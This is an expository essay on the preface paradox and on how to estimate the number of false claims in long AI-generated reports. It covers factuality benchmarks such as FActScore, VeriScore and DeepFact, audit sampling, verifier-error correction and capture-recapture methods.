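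Kim says that prefaces never admit errors outright, though R. L. Wilder's, which Makinson quoted, comes close. A larger problem for Kim's view is that some writers do have evidence of errors, such as a developer who has had thousands of a system's claims checked and found 2% of them false. Kim replies that if such a record counts as evidence, each claim becomes like a lottery ticket and the author should not believe any of them. But the ferry writer believes the founding date because of the company register, and the 2% only describes how often sources like that are wrong.

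Kim also considers a simpler explanation, that "there are errors" sounds wrong because it suggests that the author knows where they are. Adding "but I don't know where" removes that suggestion. Kim agrees that this sounds reasonable, but replies that Bill could say the same about his missing phenomenon. When a warning is based on a measured error rate, though, the simpler explanation seems right, and a publisher can say flatly that about six claims are false and that it doesn't know which.

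Clarke defends the same combination with an imagined exchange. After a historian called Jennifer finishes a series of lectures, Professor Socrates tells her that by making so many claims she has in effect claimed to have made no errors, which is arrogant. Jennifer answers that she never addressed that question, that she must be wrong about something, and that she retracts nothing. Clarke finds her answer reasonable and explains it by a change of context. During the lectures, Jennifer and her audience were ignoring the possibility that she had made a mistake. Once Socrates raises it, she no longer believes her claims outright, only that each is very likely to be true. When the next questioner asks about something else, she goes back to ignoring that possibility and believing her claims outright.

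If Clarke is right, a notice on page one qualifies the claims only while readers have it in mind, and by chapter four most won't. Clarke must also account for someone who considers the claims and the author's fallibility together. Suppose one expert tells Jennifer that team A won't win a basketball match, another tells her that team B won't, and draws are possible but extremely rare. Clarke says that Jennifer should not believe both experts and also believe that one of them is wrong, and that she should fall back on saying what the evidence suggests.

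That is plainly right for two claims, but the number matters. If *n* independent claims are each 98% likely to be true, then someone who learns that at least one is false should lower their confidence in each to

(0.98 − 0.98ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.98ⁿ).

| Claims covered by "at least one of these is false" | Confidence in each claim afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% |
| 10 | 89.1% |
| 50 | 96.9% |
| 300 | 97.995% |

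A warning about errors amounts to a retraction of both claims when a report makes only two, but it hardly changes how much a reader should trust each claim when the report makes 300. This may be why an admission of error sounds so odd on a job application and why, as Clarke observes, such disclaimers are rare in journal articles.

Announcing the number of errors in a report can amount to retracting its claims, whereas announcing that there is at least one error does not. If a publisher announced that about 150 of the 300 claims were false, each would have about a 50% chance of being true, and the publisher could hardly be said to stand behind any of them. If a claim must be at least 90% likely to be true before the publisher can believe it, the limit is 30 false claims. Above that limit, a publisher that can't tell which claims are weak should not assert any of them without qualification.

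Readers also have to treat the notice as a statement about the odds, not as another fact to reason from. Otherwise they could use it with 299 of the claims to refute the remaining one. Lissia and Sprenger prove that accepting both the notice and the claims leads to a contradiction through repeated *modus ponens* (inferring "B" from "A" and "if A, then B"), even if the reader never combines the claims into one conjunction.

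### Doubting one claim and doubting the set

"The company runs nine ships, but it may not" sounds self-defeating, while "one of these 300 claims is false" does not. According to Kim, the speaker of the first sentence asks listeners to rule out every possibility in which the company doesn't run nine ships, and then to keep one of them open. A speaker who says in advance that what follows might be wrong avoids this conflict and only weakens the force of the later statements.

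How much a warning can assert depends on what entitles people to assert things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, the most discussed answer is Timothy Williamson's, that people may assert only what they know. This rule explains why it is absurd to say "dogs bark, but I don't know that they do". The speaker makes an assertion and then denies having the authority to make it. Jonathan Kvanvig and others require only a justified belief.

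The ferry report and a flat notice can't both satisfy the knowledge norm. Nobody can know something false, so if the notice is true, the publisher has broken the norm at least once in the body. If the publisher knows all 300 claims, the notice is false. *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) explains that "warranted" does not mean "reasonable" on Williamson's account, so having good evidence for a false claim doesn't prevent a breach. Defenders of the norm say that a careful writer who gets a fact wrong has broken it but has an excuse. On that view, a publisher who announces about six errors is admitting to about six excusable breaches.

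If long odds aren't enough for anyone to know that a lottery ticket will lose, past error rates may not be enough for a publisher to know that a report contains errors, so the notice may also assert something the publisher doesn't know. In *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, Hong argues that the best way to keep knowledge closed despite the preface paradox is to accept that we do not know much in any given context. A long report would then contain few properly asserted claims, even if most everyday statements about what people know are true.

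Under a justified-belief norm, the publisher can assert all 300 claims and the notice together, because each claim is supported by its source and the notice is supported by a tally of past errors. The false claims are still faulty, but it was not improper to make them. This norm is much closer to how people treat careful reference books, which they expect to be good but not perfect.

Writers can satisfy either norm by hedging. Someone who says "there are probably about six false claims here" needs to know, or justifiably believe, only that this is probable. Similarly, a writer who marks a claim by saying "the company probably runs nine ships" makes a weaker assertion, rather than making a flat one and then taking it back. In Sanford Goldberg's version of the norm, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, the standard varies with what speaker and audience can reasonably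 take each other to believe about, among other things, how good the available information is. A publisher that states an error rate at the start therefore helps to settle what standard its claims have to meet.

### Five things a notice could contain

A publisher can follow any of these norms and still say something true but useless. "This report may contain errors" is true of any report that contains an uncertain claim, and no check could refute it. The five candidates below all commit the publisher to more than that.

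| Content of the notice | True when | What would refute it | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one claim is false | The error count is one or more | Verifying all 300 claims | Almost nothing |
| Most claims are true | Fewer than 150 are false | Finding 150 false claims | Rely on the general picture, at most |
| About six are false, say three to ten | The error count is in that range | Finding an eleventh false claim, or verifying 298 | Compare reports and decide how much checking to do |
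| These particular claims are doubtful | The marked claims really are less likely to be true | Finding, over many reports, that marked claims are true as often as the rest | Check those claims first |
| The main conclusion survives if they are false | The remaining claims still support it | Showing that the argument fails without them | Decide whether they need checking at all |

"At least one claim is false" is the safest of these to assert about the ferry report, because it is 99.8% likely to be true, and for the same reason it is nearly empty. Information theory makes this exact. A statement to which someone gave probability *p* beforehand carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. For a reader who already knows that the report has 300 independent claims with a 2% error rate:

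| Statement | Probability | Information |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim is false | 99.8% | 0.003 bits |
| Between three and ten are false | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| Exactly six are false | 16% | 2.6 bits |
| Exactly these six are false, and no others | about 1 in 6 trillion | 42 bits |

The more informative a warning is, the less likely it is to be true. A warning of "exactly six" errors would be wrong five times out of six. A range of three to ten is about as precise as the publisher can be while staying right nine times out of ten, and even that assumes the errors are independent.

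Most readers don't know the error rate beforehand, so a count is more useful to them. Suppose a reader thinks the report is equally likely to be of a kind with about six errors or a kind with about 60. A reader who is then warned of "about six" errors learns which kind it is, which is one bit of information. "At least one" is true of nearly every report of either kind, so it gives the reader practically no information about which kind this is. "Most are true" is uninformative for the same reason, since even a report with 60 errors has 240 true claims.

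The publisher needs a verifier to say where the errors are. Suppose the verifier marks 20 ferry claims as only 75% likely to be true, which leaves the other 280 at about 99.6%. The expected number of errors is still six, but five of them are now among the marked claims. A reader who checks those would find about one error for every four claims checked, instead of one for every 50. About 15 of the marked claims will probably be true, so finding that one of them is true doesn't show that the warning was wrong.

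The publisher can often tell whether the doubtful claims could change the conclusion without knowing whether they are true. Suppose the ferry report finds that 28 of 40 companies raised their fares and concludes that most did. If all six expected errors were among those 28, at least 22 companies would still have raised their fares, so the conclusion would stand. A single error could make an exact figure wrong, such as the fleet total of 31 ships. The fares conclusion would also be fragile if ten of the 28 increases came from a single trade magazine. Without those ten, only 18 increases would be left, fewer than half of the 40 companies, so the publisher should name the magazine in the notice.

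## Measuring how much of a report is true

A publisher can only write "about six of these 300 claims are false" if someone has checked claims from similar reports and counted the false ones. Checking by hand is slow, so since 2023 researchers have built programs that split a long text into claims and check each one. The resulting figure, the text's factual precision, depends on several choices made before checking starts.

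### From prose to a percentage

Suppose the ferry report says of one company: "Founded in 1987, it has grown impressively. It runs nine ships on the Baltic." A typical program must do six things to measure how much of this is true.

1. *Split the text into claims.* A language model lists the founding date, the size of the fleet and so on separately.
2. *Drop what nobody can check.* "Has grown impressively" is an opinion. Headings, questions and plans for the future go too.
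3. *Restore the context.* Nobody can look up what "it" runs, so the program puts in the company's name, and the year if the report gives one.
4. *Search for evidence.* The program may look in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, on the open web, or only on the pages that the report cites.
5. *Judge.* A person or a model reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim.
6. *Compute.* Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims to get the precision.

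Every step except the last leaves room for judgment. If the program keeps an opinion in step 2, it will probably find no support for that opinion and count it against the writer. If it searches only Wikipedia in step 4, it will miss most facts about small ferry companies.

### One sentence, two scores

The way a program splits sentences into claims can change the score a lot. Suppose a report says "Founded in 1987, the company runs nine ships on the Baltic", but the company has eleven ships and the rest of the sentence is correct. One program splits the sentence into two claims, the founding date and "runs nine ships on the Baltic". Another splits it into four: the founding date, "runs ships", "runs ships on the Baltic" and "runs nine ships". The last column of the table gives the scores if the company has no ships and only operates terminals.

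| Split | Precision if it has eleven ships | Precision if it has no ships |
|---|---|---|
| None: the whole sentence is one claim | 0% | 0% |
| Two claims | 50% | 50% |
| Four claims | 75% | 25% |

The finer split makes the writer look better when the mistake is small and worse when it is basic, because three of the four claims overlap. Real programs also produce overlapping claims. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Longwood House, which an earlier program split into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one mistake would count as three errors.

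The ferry report's count of 300 claims therefore depends on how the text is split. A finer split might produce 600 claims with the same six errors, which would raise the report's precision from 98% to 99% even though the text is the same. A coarser split lowers the figure. Biographies that ChatGPT wrote in 2023 averaged 4.4 facts per sentence. At that density, if errors are independent, a text with 98% of its facts right would have only about 91% of its sentences entirely right. Precision figures from two studies are comparable only if both studies split text in the same way, and they rarely do.

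### FActScore

The 4.4 comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who set the pattern that most later work follows. They call the pieces *atomic facts*. If A is the list of atomic facts in an answer y, and C is the source that the checker trusts, the score of the answer is

f(y) = (1 ÷ |A|) × Σ 1[*a* is supported by C],

where |A| is the number of facts, the sum runs over every fact *a* in A, and the bracket counts as 1 if C supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't. A system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Refusals don't count.

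The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the information in C neither conflicts nor overlaps. Min and colleagues chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these assumptions hold reasonably well there. The assumptions hold less well for a market report, where two trade magazines may give different fleet sizes and a wrong total matters more than a wrong middle name.

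Human checkers reviewed biographies of 183 people written by three systems. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. These scores are too old to judge a system from 2026, but two patterns still matter for long reports. Precision fell steeply for obscure people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and it was lower for facts later in the text. A checker who samples only the opening pages, or only the famous companies, will probably overestimate the report's accuracy.

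The score also depends heavily on which facts are counted. The checkers labelled about 15% of PerplexityAI's facts irrelevant to the person described, often because the system had copied stray material from its search results. The 71.5% figure counts those facts as failures, and leaving them out would raise it to about 85%. I think 85% is closer to what a reader means by "how much of this is true", though 71.5% is a fair measure of how good the biography is.

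Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, since human checking cost about $4 per biography. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but no single variant did so for all three systems. The one that nearly matched the human score on ChatGPT was almost ten points off on PerplexityAI. The variant that judged single facts best did not come closest to the overall score, because its mistakes mostly went in one direction, while those of the closest variant cancelled out. A checker can therefore be good enough for a notice about the whole report and still be poor at picking out which claims to mark.

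### LongFact, SAFE and VeriScore

Precision alone rewards saying little. A system that writes one safe sentence about each company could score 100%. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues published LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics that call for long answers, with a score that also takes length into account. If an answer has *n* claims and S of them are supported, then

P = S ÷ *n*,

R = min(S ÷ K, 1),

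F₁@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R), or 0 if S is 0.

P is precision. R approximates recall, the share of what should be in the answer that is there. Nobody can list everything an answer should contain, so K is the number of supported claims that counts as enough. F₁ is the harmonic mean of P and R, which is low if either is low.

With K at 300, the ferry report has 294 supported claims out of 300, so its precision, recall and F₁ are all 98%. If the report were cut to 34 claims, 33 of them supported, its precision would be 97%, but its recall would drop to 11% and its F₁ to 20%, which is a sensible penalty. If it were padded to 600 claims, 588 of them supported, its F₁ would rise to 99%, even though the reader would face twelve errors instead of six. The score was made for ranking systems and can't replace an error count.

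The F₁ score also depends on K. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested, 92.8%, but an F₁ of only 73.5 with K at 64, because it wrote less.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, checked LongFact answers. It used Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it could handle subjects beyond biography. It also added a step that rewrites vague references so that each claim makes sense alone, and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that the relevance step also discarded claims worth checking, and that SAFE kept claims that nobody could check, such as "I am 1000% better", and claims that nobody needed to check, such as "3.2 is a number".

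Their own program, VeriScore, extracts only *verifiable* claims, which describe one event or state together with the details needed to identify it. VeriScore gives the model a few neighbouring sentences during extraction, so the model can fill in names without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then runs one search per claim and reads up to ten results. Three people compared the two programs' lists of claims for the same texts and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

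VeriScore keeps F₁@K but sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being tested. A model's score can therefore fall because someone added wordier models to the comparison.

Researchers still use these methods, with newer models. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version of FActScore and makes the same three assumptions. *VeriFastScore* (2025) speeds up VeriScore. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, but takes K from the median number of *supported* claims, so its scores are on a slightly different scale from the original ones.

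### False, unsupported, or impossible to check

All of these scores have two outcomes, supported and not supported. A score of "12% not supported" usually doesn't mean that 12% is false, though readers will probably take it that way.

Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine, and were inconclusive for the other 135. Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague, such as one about "a systematic review" that didn't say which review. For others, the results didn't mention part of the claim or the link between its parts. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims in one category. In a 300-claim report with the same proportions, VeriScore would label 135 claims unsupported, though the evidence would contradict only about eight. The number of false claims could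 be anywhere between those two figures.

The same gap appears in the older biographies. Of 30 PerplexityAI facts that checkers had marked "not supported", Wikipedia directly contradicted 13. For another seven, the checkers had read the whole page and found no mention of something that should have been there. Five were matters of opinion, one was irrelevant, one came from a mistake in Wikipedia, and three were mistakes by the checkers.

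Three verdicts need to be kept separate. The examples come from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a JPMorganChase study of AI-written reports on shares.

| Verdict | What the checker found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False | Good evidence against the claim | The UK competition authority closed its Amazon investigation "in February 2024". The cited government page gives 3 November. |
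| Not supported by the cited page | A readable page without the claim on it | Amazon had about 10.6 billion shares. Other sources confirm it, but the cited article doesn't mention it. |
| Could not be checked | No usable page, or no evidence either way | Synopsys's purchase of Ansys was worth about $35 billion. The cited address never existed, though other sources confirm the figure. |

The second and third claims are both true, but anyone who checks only the citations will mark them as failed, as with KPMG's survey citation. The third claim belongs in its row only if the checker looks at just the link.

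Haque and colleagues had four deep research agents write reports on 25 large American companies, in the formats of two research firms. A model extracted around 20 to 30 claims from each report, and a second model compared each claim with the page cited for it. In each cell, the first figure is for one firm's format and the second is for the other's.

| Agent | Page supports the claim | Claim is not on the page | Link too general or unreachable |
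|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86% / 83% | 11% / 11% | 3% / 6% |
| Perplexity | 76% / 81% | 19% / 17% | 6% / 2% |
| Gemini | 70% / 45% | 17% / 12% | 13% / 43% |
| Grok | 53% / 41% | 34% / 46% | 13% / 14% |

In their discussion, they say that 10 to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. That fits OpenAI's reports, and Perplexity's in one of the two formats, but the full table ranges from 14% to 59%. The agents ran on 2025 models, so these levels are probably out of date. Gemini's share of unusable links, in the last column, more than tripled when only the format changed, for the same companies. A difference in Gemini's knowledge of those companies seems unlikely to explain the increase.

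The study calls the middle column the "hallucination rate", which is a poor name because the category includes Amazon's shares, which are real. The study also had a model search the web for the claims in one firm's professionally written reports. The model confirmed 76%, could not verify 19% and marked 5% as wrong, though some of that 5% turned out to be rounding or conflicting sources. So a model may be unable to verify about a fifth of a professional's claims even when there is little wrong with them.

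### How well can anyone judge the claims?

The methods described so far check reports against people's judgments and assume those judgments are correct. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on deep research reports about scientific questions, where a single claim can take hours to check.

The researchers recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health, education and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their own speciality, received six AI-written reports in reply, and picked the three they felt most confident judging. The students then judged about 40 sentences from each. The researchers hid some sentences whose answers they already knew among these, and the students had to do well on them to get full pay.

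Of the 143 hidden sentences in the final test set, 23 were sound and 120 contained a planted error. The errors imitated three kinds that the researchers had seen in real reports:

- *Collection errors* go wrong in gathering the evidence. One planted example swapped two papers, so that each got the credit for the other's finding.
- *Analysis errors* misread the evidence. "About one per 1,000 bacterial cells" became one in every 300.
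- *Generalisation errors* stretch it. A study had found that persistence was among the factors behind better listening scores, and the altered sentence made it the primary factor.

The specialists judged reports on their own questions, with money at stake. Working alone, they got 87 of 143 sentences right (60.8%). Calling every sentence unsupported would have scored 84%. Only 23 of the sentences were sound, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been planted errors that they missed.

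The researchers then showed them an AI checker's verdicts and reasons, and asked them to change their answers only where the checker had the better evidence. Accuracy rose to 80.4%. Two more rounds, each with a stronger checker, raised it to about 86% and then 90.9%.

The figures from the first audit suggest that the specialists did not simply defer to the AI checker. The checker alone was right on about 73% of the hidden sentences, so specialist and checker together did better than either alone. Specialists kept their answer about five times in six when they had been right and the checker wrong, and changed it four times in five when they had been wrong and the checker right.

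The improvement might also have come simply from looking again. The study can't rule this out, because no group looked again without AI. But in the 11% of cases where the specialist and the AI had both been wrong, no specialist found the mistake on the second look, so the improvement apparently came from the new evidence.

Building the benchmark of 944 claims from 20 reports took more than 400 hours of expert time. About two-thirds of that went on the first, unaided round for the test claims. Later rounds took less time because there was less left to dispute.

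### How the checkers did

Huang and colleagues then ran automatic checkers on the 621 claims in the test part. All the checkers used the model GPT-4.1, except in the last row.

| Checker | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | negligible |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | negligible |
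| SmolAgents | 68.8% | 87% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 89% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | not given |

About three-fifths of the test claims are supported, so a program that answered "supported" every time would have done about as well as the best of the first four. Those four are older designs that mostly read the snippets on a page of search results. That works for checking a founding date, but the evidence for a scientific claim is often spread over a whole paper, and when the snippets don't contain it, these programs tend to reject the claim. GPT-Researcher instead accepts almost everything, including a great deal that is merely on the right topic. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checker, reads the whole report for context, fetches full documents, and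 searches each one for answers to detailed questions.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the older programs because they check small claims, while the benchmark is scored on whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any part of it fails. If a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, it will reject about a third of the entirely true sentences that contain four claims.

The answer key may also slightly favour DeepFact-Eval, because in two of the three audits the specialists read its verdicts and reasons while settling the final answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan regular checks by experts. Results on other people's data are somewhat reassuring. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with known answers, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the given answers 84.6% of the time. The researchers did their own partly blind audit, found that some of SciFact's answers were wrong,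 and estimate that DeepFact-Eval was actually right in 94.7% of cases.

Checking 300 ferry claims would cost $348 at $1.16 each, or $63 in batches of ten, which is much less than a specialist's time would cost. But even an 87% accurate checker makes about 39 mistakes in 300 judgments, and the report has only six errors, so the checker's tally needs the corrections in "Estimating the errors left in one report" before it can be used as an error count.

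### Why 27% is not an error rate

Leaving out the planted errors, 27.0% of the claims in DeepFact's test set were unsupported. There are several reasons not to quote this figure as the share of a typical deep research report that is false.

The researchers chose important claims rather than a random sample, and among those they favoured ones that an automatic checker had already flagged. Suppose a report has 100 sentences, ten of them unsupported, and a checker flags eight of those ten along with twelve supported ones. If flagged sentences are three times as likely to be picked as unflagged ones, about 19% of the sample will be unsupported, nearly double the real share.

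"Unsupported" also includes sentences marked "inconclusive". For example, one report called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling in unpredictable conditions. The expert found recent surveys that praised it but none that showed it to be the best, and marked the sentence inconclusive. The sentence overstates the evidence, but it is hard to call it false.

The unit of measurement is the sentence. If each sentence contained three claims and errors were independent, 27% of sentences would fail when only about 10% of claims did.

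All these corrections lower the figure, but no one has measured by how much. The 27% supports a narrower claim: when specialists closely checked the important and suspicious parts of reports by 2025 systems, more than a quarter of the sentences were not accurate as written. That is still worrying, because readers who rely on a report's main findings are relying on those very parts.

### Scores for the systems of 2026

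*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores, but they measure something else. It scored 360 reports from nine systems on 40 tasks for several qualities, including "Evidence", which covers the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research, running on GPT-6, came first on Evidence with 86.09. LongCat scored 83.60, Kimi 76.55, Claude 69.58 and Gemini 46.11, and Qwen came last with 39.60. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, which makes LongCat.

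A model rates each report from 1 to 5 against set criteria, and the ratings are converted to an Evidence score out of 100. A score of 86 does not mean that 86% of the claims are true. For many tasks, half of the score comes from comparing the report with competing reports, so it depends on which ones are used. The model looks up only claims that might change a rating. Readers can't use the score to estimate how many errors to expect in a GPT-6 report.

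The ratings are also least reliable on Evidence. On 80 pairs of reports, the model agreed with a human judge about which was better overall 86% of the time, but about which was better on Evidence only 59% of the time, the lowest of the five qualities. Removing the fact-checks' effect on the scores did not change the overall agreement.

The checking instructions are better than most. They require separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports the claim and whether the claim is true. In a report on removing alcohol from wine, for example, the checker found that Gemini had described one machine's operating temperatures but cited a study of a different machine. The instructions also forbid treating a page that won't load as evidence against a claim, but when Wu and colleagues reviewed the checks, they found cases where the checker had marked a report down because it could not open the source.

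## Estimating the errors left in one report

To support a notice that about six of a report's 300 claims are false, someone has to check claims in that report, because an average over other reports can't show that this one is typical. (The writer's confidence can supply a forecast, as "Forecasting the number of errors in the whole report" explains, but only checking shows whether the forecast was right.) A specialist rarely has time to check all 300 claims, so the publisher has to check some and estimate the errors in the rest. Financial auditors do the same with company accounts, and several of their rules work for reports too.

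### Random claims or risky ones

Suppose a specialist has time to check 60 of the 300 ferry claims and picks them at random. Each false claim found represents an estimated five in the full report, because the sample is a fifth of the claims. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets rules for auditors of listed companies, applies the same calculation to dollars. An auditor who checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds $3,000 of overstatement projects $60,000 for all 1,000.

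The estimate of five is rough. Even if the specialist makes no mistakes, the 95% interval runs from one false claim to 24. The chance that the sample contains no false claims is 26% if the report has six, and about 5% if it has 13.

This calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the errors are already in the report and only the specialist's choice of claims is random. All six errors could come from one bad trade magazine and the interval would still hold. It would not hold if the specialist picked two whole chapters at random, because errors from one source tend to appear in the same chapter.

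The specialist could instead check the riskiest claims. In the earlier example, a verifier marked 20 ferry claims as doubtful, and these contained five of the six expected errors. Checking those 20 and 40 others would find about five errors, while checking 60 random claims would find about one. Checking the riskiest claims is much better for correcting the report, but it gives a poor estimate of the total if the result is simply scaled up. Five errors in 60 claims would imply 25 in all 300, about four times the expected number.

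The auditors' standard deals with this by excluding from the sample any items that the auditor examines in full. The auditor projects the sample's errors only onto the items the sample was drawn from, then adds the errors found in the full examination. In the ferry report, the 20 marked claims represent only themselves and contribute five errors. If the specialist picks the other 40 at random from the remaining 280, each represents seven. The estimate is then five errors if none of the 40 is false, and 12 if one is. But if all 60 checks go to the riskiest claims, no reweighting can correct the estimate, because the other 240 had no chance of being picked.

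The standard also covers items that the auditor can't examine, for example because a document is missing. The auditor first asks whether counting them all as wrong would change the conclusion, and looks for other evidence only if it would. That is a sensible way to treat claims with dead links. The standard also warns that sampling the recorded items can't reveal omitted ones, so checking the ferry report's claims won't show that it left out the largest company.

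### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

Suppose an automatic verifier, instead of the specialist, checks the 60 random claims. In earlier tests, it caught 80% of false claims and wrongly flagged 8% of true ones. If it flags six of the 60 claims, or 10%, scaling up that rate would give 30 errors in the report. Since nearly all the claims are true, most of the flags will be false alarms, and that estimate will be too high.

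If *r* is the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims the verifier catches and *c* the share of true claims it clears, then the share it flags is

p = s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r).

Solving for *r* gives

r = (p + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. For the ferry report it gives

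(0.10 + 0.92 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 2.8%,

or about eight errors in 300. As a check, 2.8% of 60 claims is about 1.7 false ones, of which the verifier catches 1.3. It also flags 8% of the 58.3 true ones, which is 4.7. Together that makes the six flags.

Small changes to the inputs move the answer a lot:

| Change | Corrected error rate | Errors in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 8 |
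| Verifier catches 70% of false claims | 3.2% | 10 |
| Verifier catches 90% of false claims | 2.4% | 7 |
| Verifier clears 90% of true claims | 0% | 0 |
| Verifier clears 94% of true claims | 5.4% | 16 |
| Seven flags instead of six | 5.1% | 15 |
| Five flags | 0.5% | 1 |
| Four flags | −1.9% | −6 |

The catch rate hardly affects the estimate here, but changing the clear rate by two points can lower the estimate to zero or raise it to 16. The impossible answer in the last row appears whenever the verifier flags fewer claims than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula on reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. That is reasonable, but a publisher shouldn't read the zero as evidence that a report has no errors.

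### How wide the interval is

The 80% and 92% are themselves estimates, from claims whose truth somebody already knew. Suppose there were 100 false and 100 true claims in that calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that allows for both the sample and the calibration. Rewritten for an error rate, it is

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + r² × s(1 − s) ÷ F + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c) ÷ T] ÷ (s + c − 1)²,

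where *n* is the number of sampled claims, and *F* and *T* are the numbers of false and true claims in the calibration set. (Their version is for accuracy, so what they call sensitivity is *c* here.)

For the ferry report, the three terms in the square brackets are about 0.0015, 0.000001 and 0.0007. The standard error is 6.5 percentage points, so a simple 95% interval would be 2.8% plus or minus 13 points. With the adjustment that Lee and colleagues use for small samples, the interval runs from 0 to 18%. The estimate is eight errors, with an interval from none to about 55.

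Roughly two-thirds of the variance comes from checking only 60 claims. A program can easily check all 300, and if it flagged 30 of them, the interval would narrow to 0 to 33 errors. Most of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about the clear rate. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by adding true claims to the calibration set. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work gives a ratio of about six true claims to every false one here.

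People who can label calibration claims could instead check the report directly. Lee and colleagues work out which approach gives the more precise estimate for the same number of human judgments. When only 2% of claims are false, the verifier must be right about 98% of the time on both true and false claims to beat direct checking. DeepFact's best checker was 87% accurate overall. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat direct checking, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

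The verifier's advantage is that a developer can reuse one calibration set for many reports. This is risky because a verifier may be good at judging one system's text and poor at judging another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured *s* + *c* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3, with an interval that included zero. Since the formula divides by this number, using Qwen's figure for Gemma's answers would make the divisor about four times too large. In one comparison, Fiedler found that borrowed calibration ranked the worse model higher, with an interval that excluded the true value.

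The catch rate also has to be for the same unit as the flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges monitoring transaction agents, had a catch rate for whole patterns of failure but flag rates for single turns of conversation, and calls its corrected figures only order-of-magnitude illustrations. Applying a catch rate for sentences to a count of flagged claims would create the same mismatch. In another batch the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover an error rate from zero flags.

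### Two proofreaders

Another method uses two people who check the same text separately, and it needs no calibration set. The mathematician George Pólya described it in the mid-1970s, though Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* traces the estimate to a 1949 article by Deming and Chandra Sekhar. It also notes that demographers use the method to estimate vital events, such as births and deaths.

Suppose one checker finds five errors in the ferry report, another finds four, and three are on both lists. The second checker found three of the first checker's five errors, or 60%. If that checker also finds 60% of all the other errors, then four is 60% of the total, which must be about 6.7. Between them the two have found six different errors, so about 0.7 remain unseen. In general, if the checkers find *a* and *b* errors and share *c*, then, as Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, sets out,

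total ≈ a × b ÷ c, and unseen ≈ (a − c) × (b − c) ÷ c.

With numbers this small, one shared error can change the estimate a lot. If the checkers had found two errors in common instead of three, the estimate of unseen errors would be three, and with one in common it would be 12. With none in common, the formula would divide by zero. Chapman's variant, (a + 1)(b + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1, avoids this and gives an estimated total of 6.5 errors in the original example.

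Both lists must also contain only real errors. Two programs seldom raise the same false alarms, so false alarms increase *a* and *b* more than *c*. If the lists had 15 and 12 entries but still only three in common, the formula would give 60 errors.

Software engineers have used the method since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Several inspectors read a design or a list of requirements, and the estimate of what they missed helps the team decide whether to inspect it again. To test such estimates, researchers need documents whose errors they already know. In one such test, described in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Briand and colleagues put 15 to 29 known defects back into each of four requirements documents and gave the documents to professional inspectors.

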